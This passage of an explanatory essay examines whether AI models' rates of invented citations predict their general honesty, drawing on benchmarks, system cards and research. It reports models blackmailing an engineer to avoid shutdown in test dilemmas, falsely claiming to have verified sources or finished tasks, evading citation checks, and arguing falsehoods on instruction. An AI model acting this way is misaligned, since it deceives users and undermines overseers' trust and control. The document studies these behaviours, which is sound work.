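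Researchers can test this explanation by asking the model, in a fresh session, what users want when they make such a request. When someone asked o1-preview this, it replied that users generally expect links and citations that lead to real sources. That answer makes the innocent explanation less likely, though a model can answer a general question correctly and still fail to apply the answer to a particular request. The wording of the first request also matters, because "Draft a sample brief" leaves much more room for fiction than "find me a case that I can cite in court".

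Because there are so many innocent explanations, whoever alleges a lie should bear the burden of proof. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) includes this principle in its instructions for a model that checks other models' answers for deception. If the evidence doesn't clearly distinguish deception from a plausible alternative, the monitor must return "none", which means only that there isn't enough evidence. By that rule, the 18 citations that the model disowns and then withdraws would not count as lies. The 12 that it defends would count only if the model rarely treated real citations the same way and clearly understood that the user wanted a real case.

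### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have made this comparison for legal or biomedical citations. The closest legal work is *LegalCiteBench*, in which Chen and colleagues tested models on both naming cases and checking citations. The citations to check were prepared test items, so the results can't show whether a model would identify its own inventions as fake. Agrawal's group questioned models about their own computer science references to find out which were invented, but didn't return to the original conversation to see whether a model would still claim that a paper existed after indicating elsewhere that it didn't.

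The experiment wouldn't be hard to run, because the step that takes the most work, checking whether the cited papers exist, is already done. The 26-model biomedical study alone found thousands of fabricated titles, and thousands of real ones for comparison. Researchers could give each title back to the model that produced it, if the developer still offers that model, and could reopen the original conversation if they had kept it.

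## Do results on citations carry over to other claims?

If a new model invents half as many references as the old one, it is safer to use but isn't necessarily more honest. It may have learned more sources, it may look them up, or it may admit more often that it has no source to cite.

### Three ways to invent fewer references

A rough formula separates these effects. Let *k* be the share of requests for which the model remembers a suitable source, *s* the share of the remaining requests for which a search finds one, and *d* the share of what is left on which the model declines. Then

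fabrication rate = (1 − k)(1 − s)(1 − d)

A model that remembers a source for 60% of requests, can't search, and declines a quarter of the rest invents a reference for 0.4 × 0.75 = 30% of requests. That rate falls to 15% if the model remembers a source for 80% of requests, if a search tool finds a source for half of the requests it can't answer from memory, or if the model declines 62.5% of the requests it can't answer.

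Only the increase in how often the model declines bears directly on honesty, because it changes what the model does when it has no source to give. Searching can also reflect honesty if the model searches because it is unsure, but often the software retrieves the reference. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) presents a tool that fetches the finished reference from a server belonging to Zotero, a reference manager. A lower fabrication rate with such a tool mostly measures how well the tool works. Fan and colleagues also found that many claims remain unsupported even with search.

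Researchers can estimate *d* by dividing the declined responses by the sum of declined and invented ones. Across the 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested without search, this gives 409 / (409 + 13,580), or 2.9%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it gives 52.1 / (52.1 + 10.2), or 84%. However, a model that always declined would score 100%.

### Reporting inventions and useful answers together

The simplest remedy is to publish all the outcomes. This table uses the results of Topaz and colleagues, with an imaginary model in the last row.

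| Model | Named a real paper | Invented a paper | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.7% | 10.2% | 52.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% to 87% | 13.0% | Under 3% |
| A model that always declines | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Which model scores higher depends on how heavily the reader penalizes invented papers. If each real paper earns one point and each invented one loses one, Opus 4.8 scores 27.5 per 100 requests and Sonnet 4.5 scores at least 71. Opus 4.8 scores higher only if the penalty is about 17 points or more. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, a penalty of 17 suits someone who wants an answer only when the model is at least 94% confident. That might be right for a court filing, but it seems excessive for a first look at the literature.

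The first column includes even irrelevant papers and those with invented authors. The table also doesn't show whether a model declined the right requests. Researchers could test this by resending the declined requests and telling the model to give its best guess. If most of the guesses were fabricated, the model had good reason to decline.

Some developers already report results this way for general knowledge. In AA-Omniscience, models answer questions on 41 topics without search, and the net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a net score of 0.49, higher than Opus 4.8's. Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate was also 6% higher. If these are percentage points, Opus 5 gave 11 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones per 100 questions, and abstained 17 fewer times.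 A report of only one of these rates would miss either the gain in accuracy or the rise in wrong answers.

### When the test becomes a training target

A program can check whether a source exists, so developers could easily penalise a model during training for every citation that isn't in an index. This would probably lower the fabrication rate, but the model might learn to cite only famous works, or to write "studies show" and cite nothing, which an existence check wouldn't detect.

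OpenAI's deception tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking include a related behaviour, "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which its researchers had found earlier in GPT-5.1 Thinking. The name suggests that the model used a calculator tool to avoid giving sources. Counting invented citations would not detect this behaviour.

Research at Anthropic gives the best evidence of what happens when developers train on a test, although it wasn't a citation experiment. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, for example, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They compared several kinds of training:

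- About 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas cut the misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%.
- Similar examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons cut it to about 3%.
- A much smaller set, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, did about as well as the largest set of dilemmas, with roughly a 28th of the text.

The advice examples also produced the best result on a separate, broader audit of the model's behaviour. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of the separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much. They report the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model they had trained on such dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved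 in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

By analogy, a model trained only to avoid inventing cases might still invent a survival rate. Training examples that explain why a lawyer needs to know that no case was found might carry over to more kinds of claims. The analogy is imperfect because a model that blackmails someone can describe what it is doing, while a model that confabulates a case may have no belief that the case is false. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from exploiting flaws in how its answers are graded, which is the main worry with a citation checker.

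Kutasov and colleagues also taught models new facts about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, using either documents or chat transcripts. Models trained on documents recalled the facts better and hallucinated less. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a chat transcript full of unfamiliar facts may teach the model that the assistant makes things up. Example answers that cite papers the model hasn't learned could have the same effect. This would fit Naboulsi's finding that fabrication rose most when an open-weight model was learning to imitate example answers.

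The same training may also affect models differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both identical alignment training. The models ended up with different values. So even if citation training made one model more honest in general, it might not do so for another.

One precaution is to write new tests after training. OpenAI revised its system card for GPT-6 Astra to identify which alignment tests it had built that way. In the revision, OpenAI also warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

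### Do measures of honesty move together?

The most direct test would be to train a model to stop inventing citations and then measure its honesty on claims that are harder to check. No published study seems to have done this. Wang and colleagues tested the opposite direction, from honesty training on general examples to behavior in particular settings.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, offer indirect evidence. In April 2026, many measures improved at once. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2% of a set of short factual questions correctly, up from about 46% for the best earlier model. When a prompt called for a tool that the model didn't have, it avoided inventing a result 84.8% of the time, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Its honesty score on questions with false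 premises rose from 76.0% to 80.0%. Because so much about the model had changed, these results don't show that a gain on one measure caused a gain on another.

Later models were less consistent. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model misreported the contents of files and earlier messages, and falsely claimed to have finished tasks, less often than previous models. But on MASK, which tests honesty under pressure, it was less honest than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When instructed to in a system prompt, the model would argue that the moon landing was faked. Its written reasoning described the claim as false but the request as "low-harm". A test that only requests references applies no such pressure, so it would probably have missed this decline.

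Anthropic reports a milder split for Claude Sonnet 5, which hallucinated much less than its predecessor but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts. None of this is direct evidence about references, because the honesty sections of the Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 cards include no separate test for invented references.

Four models in the biomedical study also appear by name on Scale Labs' MASK leaderboard, so their rankings in the two can be compared, though the versions may differ.

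| Model | MASK honesty score | Verifiable references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.1 | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.3 | At least 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.9 | 34.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.7 | 36.5% |

The same two models lead on both measures, but two unrelated rankings of four models would agree at least this well about one time in five. The share of verifiable references also depends heavily on how many papers a model has learned. Ren and colleagues found that larger models tended to have more factual knowledge and to lie more, so the two rankings could easily differ across a wider range of models.

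A model's result on one test can be a misleading guide to its result on another. GPT-5.5 was among the best models in the biomedical study, which tested references directly. Yet Karo Zieminski, in *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, calls it the worst flagship model for citation work because its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, that rate is the share it answers wrongly instead of abstaining.

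The two results are compatible. GPT-5.5 can recall a great many papers but seldom abstains when it can't recall one, and it declined fewer than 3% of the requests for references. Its tendency to answer rather than abstain therefore carried over from one test to the other, though this tendency was not apparent from its high share of real references.

### What a model reports about its own work

Many of the claims that matter most to users are about what the model has just done, such as running a test or checking a source. Even false claims of this kind are hard to interpret. A reader of a 2026 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked how to tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it accurately. The reader added that recognising and reporting a missing capability is itself a capability, and that current models largely lack it.

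A model might say that a literature review is thorough because it can't tell a thorough review from a superficial one, which makes it hard to treat every false report as dishonest. More honesty training wouldn't fix that, and a more capable model might give a more accurate report without being any more honest.

Citations make it easier to tell dishonesty from incompetence because there is a specific action to look for. The Decoder describes a test in which an AI research system listed 24 references, several with dead links, and insisted that it had verified every source. A log of the system's actions could help explain this. If the system never opened the links, the log contradicts its claim. If it opened them and misread the error pages, it may just have been incompetent. Researchers could use the same method for claims about running code or reading files, where a log also exists, but it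 wouldn't help with a claim that an argument is sound.

A model that rarely invents references can still make false claims about its own work. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in the biomedical study. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, lists failures from Anthropic's system card for the same model, including one case where it said it was watching over proposed code changes when it wasn't, and another where it fabricated a verification. These are isolated examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

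### Citations as a leading indicator

The rate of invented citations might be a leading indicator of a model's general honesty, meaning that it changes before general honesty does. The same incentive to guess applies to many kinds of question, so a developer that teaches a model to say "I don't know" when asked for a case may also be teaching it to say so on other kinds of question.

There is also some evidence of a common mechanism. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's activations into short descriptions to examine transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning. It reports that when Claude Opus 5 invented facts, the descriptions often represented the content as fabricated. If the same representation appears for invented cases and invented statistics, training a model to act on it could improve honesty about both. But the transcripts weren't a random sample, most came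 from an early version of the model, and the descriptions may be inaccurate. Results from probes trained on open-weight models are evidence against a common mechanism, since a probe for false titles didn't even detect false authors.

A stronger objection is that citations are unusual. Fake ones are embarrassing, easy to measure and have been in the news for years, so developers have every reason to fix them first. Models may therefore have improved only on errors that a lookup can catch. Claude Fable 5.2 invented almost nothing in the Thai law test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model with looser safeguards. In a biology exercise described there, Mythos still invoked literature "with only shallow contextual relevance". That is a failure of judgement and not necessarily of honesty, but it would still mislead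 a reader who relied on the citation.

If a model invents references when it is free to decline and anyone can check, there is little reason to expect it to be more honest about claims that nobody can check. But volume numbers and author lists are unusually hard to remember, so a model that makes them up may still be reliable on better-known facts. A good result is much weaker evidence about other claims, especially if the model could search or its developer had trained it on similar requests.

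Developers save versions of a model throughout training, so they could test how well the indicator works. They could give each version a citation test without search, along with tests of false claims about its own work, and check whether changes in how often it declines to answer on the citation test predict later changes in its results on the other tests.
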